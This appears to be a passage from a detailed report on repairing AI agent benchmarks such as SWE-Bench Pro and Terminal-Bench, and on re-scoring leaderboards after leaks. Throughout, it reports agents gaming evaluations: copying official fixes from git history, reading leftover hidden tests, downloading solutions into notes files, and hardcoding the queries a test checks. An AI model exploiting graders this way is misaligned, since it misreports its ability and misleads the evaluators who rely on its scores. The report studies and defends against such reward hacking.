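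The method suits benchmarks where the result is a patch. On Terminal-Bench, the result may include installed software or a running server, which a patch can't carry over. Zeng and colleagues partly solve this for programming projects by copying the agent's whole workspace into a separate container and rebuilding the program from its source code, so a ready-made binary doesn't count toward the score.

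### Closing a route and closing a channel

Poolside's agents kept finding new ways to reach the same fixes, so blocking one route was not enough. Luo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of closure. Route closure means that replaying the recorded exploit in the rebuilt task no longer retrieves the protected information. Empirical channel closure means that no fresh attempt reaches that information by any route, for a stated set of agents and harnesses and number of attempts. Maintainers need channel closure, but because it is a measurement and not a proof, a stronger agent could overturn it. Luo and colleagues tested the distinction on three tasks.

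In a SWE-Bench Pro task based on Ansible, a tool for managing computers, an agent copied the official fix from the git history. The repair had to change the container that the harness ran. Rewriting the prompt or the grader wouldn't have helped, nor would deleting the fixing commit from the task's configuration, which named it in a field that the harness never executed. Scale AI tried one repair written by a person and another produced automatically, and both removed the fix from the container. After either repair, the replayed exploit failed and fresh agents passed the task legitimately.

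The second task came from Agents' Last Exam, another agent benchmark. It asks the agent to create a file describing the parts and joints of an industrial robot, using 3D models of the parts. Three AI models had passed by downloading an existing description, each from a different online repository. Blocking one repository would have left the others available, so Scale AI blocked all external network access.

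Each model then had three fresh attempts, and only one of the nine passed. In that attempt, Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote its own program to read the shapes and calculated the joints from them. The pass shows that an agent can solve the task honestly. The other two models' failures don't prove that they can't, because a model that succeeds 63% of the time would still fail all three attempts about one time in 20.

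The third task, also from SWE-Bench Pro, shows why a replay isn't enough. An early version of the repair blocked the recorded route through the git history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the container. The replayed exploit failed, but when Scale AI ran fresh agents, one read the copy in one of seven attempts. The team removed the copy and ran two models again, which resulted in one legitimate pass and no access to the protected content. A replay would also miss CAIS's hidden copy of the git history, but a more thorough agent might find it.

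The last clean run is weaker evidence than it looks. Luo and colleagues describe it as a pass@4 run across two models, which probably means four attempts each. If every attempt had a one-in-seven chance of finding the copy, the chance that all eight would miss it is

(6/7)^8 ≈ 0.29.

A run like this would have come out clean 29% of the time even if the copy had still been there. It would take 20 clean attempts to bring that figure below 5%. The team knew which file it had removed, so it didn't have to rely on the run alone, but the run is weak evidence about whether undiscovered copies remain. Luo and colleagues present the three repairs as proofs of concept, but one such case is enough to show that a patch can pass a replay while leaving the answer in place.

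### From the first report to the official images

A user reported the history leak on SWE-Bench Pro's code repository in 2025, the year the benchmark came out. SWE-bench's own patch that September did not fix SWE-Bench Pro, which has separate images. A mirrored copy of the project page, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, has news entries up to 9 February 2026. They mention a repair to slow tasks and the removal of outdated tests, but not the leak. This omission is weak evidence that nobody had fixed the leak, though later reports also suggest that.

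CAIS patched the adapter, the code that converts SWE-Bench Pro into Harbor's format, and published a repaired copy of all 731 tasks under its own name. It warned that the official images in Harbor's registry "may remain unpatched". CAIS's page has no date, but the repair was made before May 2026, because Harbor numbers proposed code changes in order and CAIS's have much lower numbers than the ones Poolside sent later.

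That gave users a safer version immediately, but it left two versions of the same 731 tasks in circulation. With its fixes in place, CAIS measured 54.7% for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. The leak may not be the cause of this difference. CAIS's score for Opus 4.6, in a different scaffold, was 3.3 points higher than the one Anthropic had reported, so differences in set-up could explain either gap.

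Poolside published its findings on 11 May 2026. Dan and colleagues cite a second report of the SWE-Bench Pro leak from that year, apparently by Adams. Poolside had found the same leak in Multi-SWE-bench, another multilingual benchmark, and sent code changes to the maintainers of both benchmarks and to Harbor's adapters for them. Harbor's SWE-Bench Pro adapter needed another patch, which suggests that CAIS's earlier one had not fully fixed the leak there. Adams and colleagues say that Scale AI and the Harbor team responded quickly but don't say when anyone adopted the changes.

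The official version was still vulnerable later that month. Abadji, Abdin and colleagues (2026) write in Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* that all four agent benchmarks they used could be exploited through either leaked history or web search. They patched the SWE-Bench Pro images themselves, and the finished Laguna M.1 model scored 49.2% on them. The suspicious 64% came from an earlier version of the model, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the leak's effect alone.

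By September 2026, Scale AI had clean images. One of the repairs that Luo and colleagues describe uses an image labelled v1.1, with the later history removed. The images for SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October, also have no fixing commits in their history. Scale AI therefore changed its images between the second half of May and September 2026. The exact date does not appear to be public, and it isn't clear whether ordinary users could get the v1.1 images before V2 came out. The official images kept leaking for at least about four and a half months after the first report, and possibly for closer to a year.

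Much of this delay comes from the number of places that need the same fix. SWE-PolyBench, a related benchmark, had clean published images, but Poolside found that the code for building them still produced the leak, so users who built their own images would be exposed. After CAIS's patch, Harbor's version of SWE-Bench Pro may have had repaired code but old published images, which would expose users who downloaded them. A maintainer has to repair both the build code and the published images, and a new version number helps users check which images they have.

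### An acceptance test for a patch

Luo and colleagues' procedure amounts to a practical test that a repaired task should pass before it goes back into use:

1. Replay the exploit. Rebuild the container, repeat the actions from the recorded trajectory and confirm that they no longer retrieve the answer. Nothing except the repair should differ between the old and new containers.
2. Run the reference solution, which must still get full marks. An empty submission should get none. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the official patch passes all 642 tasks and an empty patch fails them all.
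3. Run fresh agents on the repaired task, several times each and preferably with more than one model.
4. Audit the new passes by the same standard that exposed the original problem. A new pass could come from a different exploit, and without the audit it would look like proof that the task is still solvable.

The fresh runs are the main expense. Dan and colleagues spent an average of $2.90 per task on the runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. At that price, one attempt at each of the 642 tasks costs about $1,900, and 20 attempts at each cost about $37,000. If the same repair applies to every task, a maintainer can pool the results across tasks. If none of the 642 attempts then reaches the answers, the 95% upper limit on the rate of access is about 0.5%.

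Pooling works for a fault that all the containers share, but it can easily miss a stray file in one of them. A single attempt with a one-in-seven chance of finding the file would miss it 86% of the time. It makes sense to also search every image directly for the fixing commit and the text of the hidden tests. This takes little effort and should find any plain copy. Zeng and colleagues' verifiers similarly search agents' workspaces for copied code, including inside compressed files.

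At least some of the fresh agents should be trying to find the leak, because an ordinary agent may solve the task without looking for it. Luo and colleagues point to earlier work on the hacker-fixer loop, in which one agent attacks the verifier, another repairs it and a third checks that legitimate solutions still pass. On KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, the loop cut the attackers' success rate from 62% to 0%.

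Sometimes a repair stops the exploit, but afterward no fresh agent passes the task. The reference solution shows that the verifier accepts correct work, but an agent may not be able to find that solution from the instructions alone. Luo and colleagues report such a task as "structurally sealed but not yet validated for reuse". Until an agent passes it honestly, a maintainer can't tell whether the task is very hard or agents could only pass it by using the leak.

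## Re-scoring, removing or flagging results already published

Repairing a container makes the scores of new runs more accurate, but it doesn't change the results already on the leaderboard. Maintainers have to decide separately what to do with those. They usually have the stored patches and sometimes the trajectories, but they may no longer have access to the agents that produced them.

### The options for an old entry

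Maintainers can leave a published score unchanged or flag it. They can score the exploited attempts as zero, or exclude them from both the passes and the total number of attempts. They can also re-run the agent in the repaired environment or remove the submission.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and an agent passed 140 of them, so the leaderboard shows 70%. An audit then shows that 30 of the 140 passes relied on an exploit. After fixing the flaw, the maintainer reruns the agent on those 30 tasks, and it passes 12 of them legitimately.

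| Response | Calculation | Score | Passes credited on the 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave or flag | 140/200 | 70.0% | 30 |
| Set to zero | 110/200 | 55.0% | 0 |
| Discard | 110/170 | 64.7% | about 19 |
| Re-run | 122/200 | 61.0% | 12 |
| Remove | – | no score | – |

The scores differ because each response makes a different assumption about how the agent would have done on the 30 tasks without the exploit. If h is the share of them it would have passed honestly, its score should be

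(110 + 30h) / 200.

Leaving the score alone assumes that the agent would have passed all of the exploited tasks without the exploit, and setting the attempts to zero assumes that it would have passed none. Discarding the attempts assumes that it would have passed these tasks at the same rate as the other 170, about 65%. Only the re-run measures the actual rate, which was 40%.

An agent may be more likely to look for a shortcut on tasks it can't solve, in which case h will be lower on the discarded tasks than elsewhere. Discarding also rewards attempts to cheat. Suppose a second agent does equally well on the other 170 tasks, but tries the 30 honestly and fails them all. It scores 55%, while the agent that used the exploit scores 64.7%. Scoring exploited attempts as zero removes that advantage. It also keeps every entry on the same 200 tasks, which discarding does not.

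Scoring exploited attempts as zero usually underestimates what the agent can do, because an agent that copies an answer it could have worked out still loses the point. The score therefore reflects conduct as well as ability. Zeroing is easier to defend as a rule that agents get credit only for tasks they actually did. It requires only a stored record that shows which attempts to change.

A flag makes sense while an audit is still under way, or when the maintainer can show that the exploit's effect was small. But people who copy the score into a chart or a launch post can easily omit the flag. Removal makes sense when the maintainer no longer trusts the submission as a whole, because no reliable set of attempts is left to re-score.

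Re-running the agent gives the best answer if it is still available, but the developer may have withdrawn the model, or a start-up may have changed its product since the submission. Cost is often a smaller obstacle than availability. At the $2.90 per task that Scale AI's team spent on SWE-Bench Pro V2, re-running 30 tasks would cost less than $100.

### Checking the options against SWE-Bench Pro

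How maintainers re-score copied solutions can greatly change a model's result. Dan and colleagues found a frontier model copying solutions on 351 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and 237 of those passes held up with GitHub blocked. Counting the 237 lowers the model's score by 15.6 percentage points, whereas setting all 351 to zero would lower it by 48.0.

In this case h is 237/351, or about 0.68. Jain's audit of Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark implies a similar value. Scoring the passes that had retrieved the fix as zero would lower the model's score by 54.9 points, but re-running it in the closed environment lowered the score by only 14.1. If the whole drop came from those tasks, the model could solve about 74% of them without the fix. For both models, zeroing removes between three and four times as many points as re-running.

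Discarding the tasks the model copied may come closer to the re-run score than zeroing them. Dan and colleagues don't give the model's total score, but if it had passed 585 of the 731 tasks (80%), zeroing would leave 32.0%, discarding 61.6% and re-running 64.4%. This close match depends on the model being about as good at the tasks it copied as at the rest. In the 200-task example, the model was worse at the tasks it copied, so discarding gave too high a score.

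The maintainer should re-run either the exploited attempts alone or every task. Re-running all the passes but none of the failures would be unfair, because an honest pass that involved some luck may fail the second time, while an unlucky failure gets no second chance. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking the leak turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Re-running only the passes would have shown a loss of 186 tasks instead of 171, a difference of about 2 percentage points on 731 tasks.

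Superconductor re-ran its private benchmark, which consists of 10 changes to its own code, after finding that agents had copied official solutions. Rajendhran reports in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* that the company checked 339 attempts by 38 agent configurations and found that 49 had retrieved the official solution. In 32 of these the agent reused the solution directly, and in the other 17 it read the solution and relied on it. Before the re-run, the company excluded the 49 attempts and closed the routes to the solutions. It found no sign of the official solutions in the new logs.

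The leading entry, xAI's Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting in the Cursor scaffold, fell to eighth place, and Composer 2.5 fell from eighth to sixteenth. GPT-5.4, which had no contaminated attempts, ended up sharing the lead with Fable 5, which had one. Discarding the contaminated attempts without re-running them would have left only 3 tasks to judge Grok 4.5 by, because it had copied on the other 7. Public leaderboards with dozens of outside submitters usually can't re-run everything, but the company could because it ran all the agents itself and had only 10 tasks.

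### Terminal-Bench's integrity update

Terminal-Bench depends on outside submissions, and its maintainers have used several of these responses. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes the earliest case. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted a result for its agent OB-1 that seemed to put the agent in first place. The company had set the time limit for every task to 30 minutes, although most tasks allow only 5. This gave the agent more time on 75 tasks, less on 3 and the same on 2.

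The maintainers believed OpenBlock had acted in good faith. On 9 September they announced they had replaced the score with a footnote until the company resubmitted. By the next day OpenBlock had sent in results with the correct limits, and OB-1 was again the highest-scoring agent. The maintainers also clarified their documentation and wrote a checklist for approving submissions.

This was a good way to use a flag. The footnote replaced the score, so nobody could copy an inflated number from the board. The submitter, who had the agent and wanted the place on the board, was responsible for re-running it.

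The next, more serious case involved OB-1, which entered the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard on 7 March 2026 and was in first place on 13 March. That day, Monk Z (2026), in *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*, accused OpenBlock of shipping the agent with recorded solutions to benchmark tasks. Monk Z works on Ante, a competing agent that had twice led the leaderboard, but the maintainers later confirmed the main point of the accusation.

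They did so in an integrity update for the 2.0 leaderboard, which is undated but was online by 8 June 2026. OB-1 therefore lost its place within about 12 weeks of the accusation. The update thanks the Terminal-Bench community but doesn't name any accuser. Outsiders were also auditing other submissions. According to Rajendhran, *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, an independent audit by DebugML, found thousands of instances of cheating in at least 28 benchmark submissions. It isn't clear whether the maintainers wrote their update before or after that audit, or in response to it.

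Under the update, Terminal-Bench zeroes single attempts for reward hacking and takes down whole submissions for cheating. The maintainers then decide case by case whether the organisation may submit again. The update lists four cases:

| Entry | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OB-1 on Terminal-Bench 1.0 | The submitter changed the time limits | OpenBlock resubmitted shortly afterwards |
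| OB-1, later case | The submitter stored encrypted solutions in the agent | Removed from the board; OpenBlock apologised publicly |
| Pilot, from QuantFlow | The submitter uploaded each task's tests while setting up the agent | Removed from the board and invited to resubmit |
| ForgeCode | The agent downloaded solutions from the internet into its notes file | The affected attempts set to 0 |

A submission can count as cheating even if the submitter didn't mean to cheat. QuantFlow said the test files were accidentally left over from adapting its own automated testing code. The maintainers still removed the entry, which makes sense because the agent could have read the tests on any task. The explanation may have influenced their decision to invite QuantFlow to resubmit. The update mentions no such invitation for OB-1, the case involving encrypted solutions.

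ForgeCode is the closest case to the line between cheating and reward hacking. Its agent starts by writing a notes file, and in several attempts it put a solution from the internet into that file. If the company had shipped the same file with the agent, it would have been supplying task-specific information, which counts as cheating under the rules. The maintainers treated it as reward hacking because the agent found the solution during the run. This is reasonable, since writing notes before starting work is ordinary for an agent. But it means that a submitter whose design makes copying more likely risks losing only the attempts in which the maintainers catch it.

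The update doesn't give the number of ForgeCode attempts the maintainers changed or the agent's scores before and after. In late July 2026, a banner on the web page for ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter* still claimed first place with 81.8%. It isn't clear whether that figure includes the attempts later set to zero. By then Terminal-Bench also had a separate leaderboard for version 2.1. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports that the developers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for that version.

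### Trajectories, an agent judge and the right to challenge

To catch later cases, the update requires submitters to provide trajectories for all passing attempts. An agent judge will check each of these attempts for reward hacking, and submitters can challenge its findings. The maintainers also promise to publish the judge so that submitters can check their own results before uploading them.

The trajectory rule is the most useful of these measures for old results. If the maintainers learn of a new exploit later, they can search the stored attempts and zero the affected ones without anyone rerunning an agent. They don't say in the update what they will do with entries submitted without trajectories, or whether they will run the judge on entries already on the leaderboard. The ForgeCode case shows that they were willing to re-score existing results, at least when they had evidence of a specific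 problem.

The judge checks only passing attempts. This saves effort and is enough to correct scores, since a failed exploit adds nothing to the score, but it would not be enough to measure how often agents try to cheat.

The right to challenge matters because a few errors by a usually accurate judge can change the ranking. On the version 2.1 board, each agent makes five attempts at each of 89 tasks, or 445 attempts in total. Suppose an agent passes 356 without cheating, for a score of 80%, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of those passes. The agent loses about 7 passes, or 1.6 points. In July 2026, the top two entries on that board were 0.3 points apart.

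Publishing the judge lets an honest submitter find and fix a problem before it leads to a public accusation, but it also lets a dishonest one keep changing an agent until the judge no longer flags it. A trajectory also can't show everything about how a submitter prepared an agent. The maintainers have automatic checks for misconfigured submissions, but they say they also rely on the community to detect cheating after the fact. In OB-1's case, a rival found the evidence by examining the agent's software package.

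### Publishing the score under more than one rule

Readers can't tell from Terminal-Bench's update how much zeroing changed ForgeCode's score. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, avoids this problem. Each of 14 models attempted every task eight times, for 2,912 attempts in all. Language models reviewed every attempt, and people checked each counted finding against the commands, the instructions and the grader.

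The team found 38 attempts (1.3%) in which an agent had deliberately tried to exploit the benchmark. Thirty of these had already scored zero. The team changed the other eight scores to zero and released the original grades with the audit data. It also lists 11 borderline cases that it decided not to count, so readers who would classify attempts differently can see which scores to change.

Six of the eight attempts came from a task in which agents write a program to turn drawings into 3D models. The agents' programs returned stored copies of the public examples, or pieces cut from them, instead of interpreting the drawings. In the other two attempts, an agent stored working data outside the area the task allowed. Cole and colleagues don't know how much that contributed to those two scores.

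Zeroing the eight attempts changed no rank and lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. The effect was small partly because each model's average covers 208 attempts, so a single attempt can contribute at most 0.48 points. On the drawing task, the team had also set the score for copying the public examples as the baseline, which counts as zero on the leaderboard. Three of the six copied results had therefore already scored zero, and the other three had earned between 3 and 21 points out of 100 on that attempt.

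Cole and colleagues ran every attempt themselves, so they had complete trajectories and could make the corrections before readers relied on the scores. This would be harder for a maintainer with years of outside submissions, but a maintainer can still release both grades whenever the individual results are available. Dan and colleagues do something similar for SWE-Bench Pro V2, publishing each run's grade for every task from both the agent's own container and the clean one.

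The choice of rule can matter far more when a score comes from a fitted curve. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run on the same basic scaffold. METR published the result under three rules:

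| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, but in the 200-task example the unchanged score was less than 1.3 times the score after zeroing. The time horizon is more sensitive because it depends heavily on a few long tasks. If the model cheated on several of them, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends largely on how those attempts are treated. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

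METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Instead, it used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That conclusion is weaker than an independent measurement because some of the evidence came from the developer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

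If METR had published only its standard result, readers would have seen 11.3 hours with an upper limit of 40, and could easily have missed that the result depended on how METR detected and treated cheating. Publishing all three estimates takes almost no extra work once someone has labelled the attempts, but other people may quote whichever one suits them. METR reduced that risk by naming its standard rule and saying plainly that none of the estimates was reliable.

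### UTBoost's corrections to SWE-bench

Sometimes outsiders do the re-scoring. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for incorrect patches that SWE-bench had accepted. Defects in the tasks had let these patches pass, so the team could retest the stored patches without trajectories or access to the agents.

The researchers used a language model to write extra tests, then compared how the official fix and each agent's patch behaved on them. In one task, an agent had to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test covered only x and y values that were missing together. A patch that had passed it caused an error on an extra test in which only x was missing. When the official fix and an agent's patch behaved differently, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were at fault.

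The team also repaired the program that reads test results from the logs. It had sometimes treated a line of description as the name of a test, so it checked the wrong thing. The repair changed the list of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

Together, the extra tests and the repaired program showed that 169 accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. Yu and colleagues recalculated the leaderboard as it stood on 15 December 2024, leaving out agents whose patches were not available. Eleven of the 45 remaining entries, or 24.4%, changed rank. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks, they found 176 wrong patches, and 18 of 44 entries changed rank.

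The score corrections behind the 24.4% were small. On SWE-bench Verified, 43 of 45 scores changed, but none fell by more than 1.6 points. Amazon's Q Developer Agent, in first place, lost 7 passes and fell from 55.0% to 53.6%. The second-place agent, devlo, lost 3 and fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, which left the two tied. Ranks changed because the entries' scores were so close. A maintainer who knew only that the defects changed scores by less than 2 points might have left the leaderboard alone, and some entries would have stayed in the wrong order.

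Yu and colleagues also report corrections only to patches that had wrongly passed, and no score in their tables rises. But a faulty grader can also reject good work, as SWE-Bench Pro's did in 44 runs when it couldn't add its hidden tests. A maintainer who re-scores a whole leaderboard should therefore regrade the stored failures as well as the passes. Otherwise, the scores of agents whose correct patches failed will stay too low.

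Applying these corrections would have been cheap for a major benchmark. Writing the extra tests cost an average of $1.60 per task, or about $800 for 500 tasks, and testing the patches on both benchmarks took 300 hours on cloud servers. The team released its code and data.

It isn't clear whether SWE-bench's maintainers adopted the corrections in *UTBoost*. The paper's "updated" leaderboards are the researchers' own tables, and it doesn't report any change to the official board. When the maintainers later responded to the git-history flaw, they seem to have left old entries as they were, which suggests that they don't routinely re-score, though they may have done so in this case. If they didn't adopt the corrections, the official board would have continued to show Amazon's agent ahead of devlo.

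### Scale AI's version 1 leaderboard

Scale AI was better able to correct its SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard, because it ran models itself in a shared scaffold. But its public leaderboard for version 1 shows no sign of a correction for the leaked git history.

On 22 October 2026 the Scale AI leaderboard listed 25 entries. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was first with 61.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 59.1%. No entry had a flag about exploits, and the page didn't show which version of the containers each model had used or mention SWE-Bench Pro V2. Since V2 also came out in October, Scale AI may have updated the page after that date.

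A comparison with an earlier copy of the board suggests that many old scores stayed up. In January 2026, Scale AI listed seven models and described the results as initial runs, subject to change. Four of the seven had the same score in October: Claude 4 Sonnet at 42.70%, Claude 4.5 Haiku at 39.45%, Kimi K2 at 27.67% and gpt-oss-120b at 16.20%. Exact matches to two decimal places would be unlikely if Scale AI had rerun all four in repaired containers.

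Two other scores did change. GPT-5 rose from 36.30% to 41.78%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet slipped from 43.72% to 43.60%. The board lists no reason for either change. Closing a leak should not raise a score by more than 5 points, so GPT-5's increase probably had another cause, such as different settings or a repaired task.

The unchanged scores may be close to correct. Agents from 2025 seem to have used leaked history much less than later ones, and Scale AI might have checked these runs and found nothing worth changing, though it hasn't said so on the leaderboard. The newer entries are harder to trust because the official containers were still leaking in May 2026, and the leaderboard doesn't show whether each model ran before or after the repair.

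Scale AI already flags other differences between runs. An asterisk marks models that ran in a different scaffold, and grey text marks those that ran with a cost limit and only 50 turns. Scale AI could flag entries from containers that still held the later history in the same way. This would require no new runs, only a record of which container version each entry used.

Readers still need that information even though V2 exists. Dan and colleagues report V2 scores for 11 systems, none of which uses a model on the October version 1 board, and they don't say what should happen to the old entries. So anyone who wants Scale AI's public score for GPT-5.4 or Muse Spark 1.1 has to use version 1.

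## Releasing a corrected version or a verified subset

In 2024, the SWE-bench team and OpenAI dealt with two problems that repairing the containers could not have fixed. Some issue reports were too unclear to work from, and some hidden tests rejected correct fixes. Professional developers reviewed tasks for both problems, and 500 of the tasks that passed became SWE-bench Verified. Buchanan and colleagues point out that this kind of release filters a benchmark instead of repairing it.

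A patch is enough when an agent has access it shouldn't have, or when the grading program parses its own output incorrectly. But when a task's instruction and tests disagree, the tests would mark correct work as wrong even in a perfectly sealed container, so the maintainer has to change the tasks themselves, which also changes what the benchmark's average score means.

### What the 2024 review covered

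The reviewers' two checks protect agents from failing unfairly, but they don't show whether the tests would accept a wrong solution or what else an agent could read in the container. A task could therefore pass review with its official fix still in the git history.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked 49 of the 500 tasks for wrong solutions that pass the tests. Rajan gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, the issue, the tests a patch had to pass and the first 30 lines of the official fix. The model then tried to write patches that passed without solving the issue. A passing patch might still be correct, so Rajan compared each one with the official fix by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. On 11 tasks (22.4%), at least one passing patch behaved differently from the official fix. Without this comparison, the count would have been 14, because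 on three tasks the supposed exploit was just the official fix.

A stronger attacker, Sonnet 5.5, found such patches on 28 or 29 of the 49 tasks in each of three runs, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. These counts are on the high side because many of the differences appeared only on inputs the issue never mentions, where a different answer may be acceptable. Counting only inputs the issue describes leaves 4 tasks for Sonnet 4 and between 9 and 12 for Sonnet 5.5. The sample covers only 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rate for the full set could be quite different. Still, the 2024 review wasn't designed to catch any of these cases.

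Later releases have used "Verified" for other kinds of work. Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified is an edited version of all 89 tasks by the AI developer Z.ai. SWE-Bench Pro Verified revises 102 tasks and blocks access to code hosts. WebArena Verified, which ServiceNow Research released in 2026, contains 812 audited website tasks. It seems to keep the whole set, since the original WebArena also had 812 tasks, although Buchanan and colleagues group it with filtered subsets such as SWE-bench Verified. Keeping every task makes sense for a fault like the wrong travel time that WebArena accepted, because the maintainer can correct the answer check without changing the question.

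### Four ways to change the tasks

In the invented leap-day task, suppose the hidden tests require a particular error message for an invalid date, but the issue report doesn't mention it. An agent can get every date right and still fail. The maintainer has four options:

| Change | On the leap-day task | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the instruction | State the required message | Agents now attempt a slightly different task, so the maintainer has to run them again |
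| Change the test | Accept any error for an invalid date | The work is the same but the pass rule differs, so the maintainer can re-score stored patches |
| Discard the task | Remove it | The average covers fewer tasks, and anyone with task-level results can recalculate old scores |
| Select a subset | Keep only tasks that meet a criterion, such as clear wording or high difficulty | The score describes that kind of task, not the original mix |

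Discarding faulty tasks takes the least work, but they aren't a random sample. Of the 28 tasks that Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired for version 2.1, 19 were in the benchmark's hard category, 7 were medium and 2 were easy. Repairing them took much more review, but discarding them would have left an easier benchmark.

### How Scale AI repaired SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro V2, which Scale AI and Reflection AI released in October 2026, uses all four kinds of change. Dan and colleagues discarded 89 of the 731 public tasks, leaving 642. They made task-specific repairs to 391 of these and left the other 251 unchanged except for general improvements to the grading code.

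After an earlier automated audit and a round of edits, the team looked for remaining defects in two ways. First, a language model compared each task's instruction with its tests and official patch, without running anything. It flagged 161 tasks, and a person reviewed the flags. Second, the team ran four agent set-ups on every task and had a model judge whether the agent or the task was at fault for each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new. Some defects are easy to miss when reading a task and become obvious only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

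The team hired 23 engineers to review the flags on these 200 tasks, and each engineer worked in a programming language they used professionally. The review took 404 hours, or about two hours per task. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, including 26 where the audit had wrongly claimed that the instruction gave away the solution. A maintainer who accepted every automated flag would therefore have rewritten or discarded a fair number of sound tasks.

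Dan and colleagues count each changed task once, under its main defect:

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something that the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instruction gives away the solution or details of the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
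| The grading set-up or container decides the score | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 changed tasks make up 66% of the original set, but on 223 of them the team changed only the grading files, often just to run fewer irrelevant tests. The other 257 tasks make up 35% of the set, which is much closer than 66% to OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken.

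### Instructions, hidden tests and blind solving

The engineers required each instruction to state any behaviour that the official patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the patch implements it. For example, one task asks the agent to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents used its folder name, "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". No set-up had solved the task before the engineers changed the instruction to include dropping ".app". All five systems in the comparison solved it afterwards.

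When a test conflicted with its instruction and the test was wrong, the engineers discarded the task rather than edit the test to match. Dan and colleagues argue that loosening a test changes what the benchmark measures. The engineers changed only one hidden test, adding a check that made it stricter.

To check a revised instruction, a second engineer implemented it without having seen the original task or the official patch. The team kept the edit only if this implementation passed the hidden tests. SWE-Bench Pro Verified used trial runs by models instead. A person is a better check, because a model may have memorized what the tests require even if the instruction is still unclear.

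It isn't clear that every edit was checked by blind solving. Dan and colleagues say that a second engineer verified every revised instruction. But they also describe a final review that edited another 116 of the 167 instructions the team changed, and their account of that review doesn't mention blind solving.

Discarding tasks affected scores in both directions. By the team's categories, 46 of the 89 discarded tasks had defects that mainly made correct work fail, 37 had weak tests or instructions that gave too much away, and 6 had no confirmed defect. Suppose an agent passed 600 of the original 731 tasks (82.1%) and, among the discarded tasks, failed only the 46 that rejected correct work. After the discards, it would have 557 passes out of 642 (86.8%), a rise of almost 5 points before any repair to the remaining tasks had an effect.

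### V2's scores and the Hard split

Scores on V2 were already close to the maximum at release. Opus 5 in Claude Code resolved 99.4% of the tasks, Fable 5.1 resolved 99.1%, and Haiku 5.5, the lowest of the 11 systems, resolved 87.2%. Dan and colleagues argue that the set is still useful for comparing cheaper models and for checking whether a change to an agent product has broken something. Both uses depend more on correct grading than on difficulty. They also point out that each of the 642 tasks was solved by at least one system. This is good evidence that no task is impossible, but weaker evidence that the grading is correct, since it only shows that a patch passed the tests for each task.

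The team also published a Hard split to distinguish between the stronger systems. A task was a candidate if at least two of five model families had failed it. Experts reviewed the 54 candidates and kept 51. Systems scored between 52.9% and 98.0% on those 51.

The split magnifies some gaps. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash score 96.9% and 94.9% on the full set, a gap of 2 points. On the 51 tasks in Hard, Astra resolves 46 and Gemini 30, a gap of 31 points. It is useful to know that almost all of the difference between them comes from these tasks, but a reader who saw only the Hard scores would overestimate how often the two models differ.

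Choosing tasks that certain models failed also puts those models at a disadvantage, and some of their failures may have been bad luck. The engineers edited 39 of the 51 instructions after the selection, so some of the tasks may no longer be as hard as they were when chosen. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that even the Hard split doesn't clearly separate the four best systems. It is probably most useful for comparing systems below the frontier.

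### Attacking V2 after the repair

In November 2026, Rajan reported exploitable grading on 23 of 100 V2 tasks, with each repository given a proportionate share of the sample. Sonnet 5.5 attacked each task once with only the information an agent would have, and once with the tests as well. A passing patch counted as an exploit only if it then failed an extra test, run in the task's own container, that the official patch passed. One such patch was supposed to rewrite database queries in general but contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

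Given the sample size, the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 32% of V2's tasks at 95% confidence. It could also be higher, because on another 35 tasks the attacker produced a passing patch that Rajan's checks could not confirm as right or wrong. However, the total includes attacks by a model that had read the hidden tests, which an ordinary agent never sees. Models also judged whether each patch was wrong, and no person checked their judgements, though the failed extra tests are firmer evidence than a model's opinion alone.

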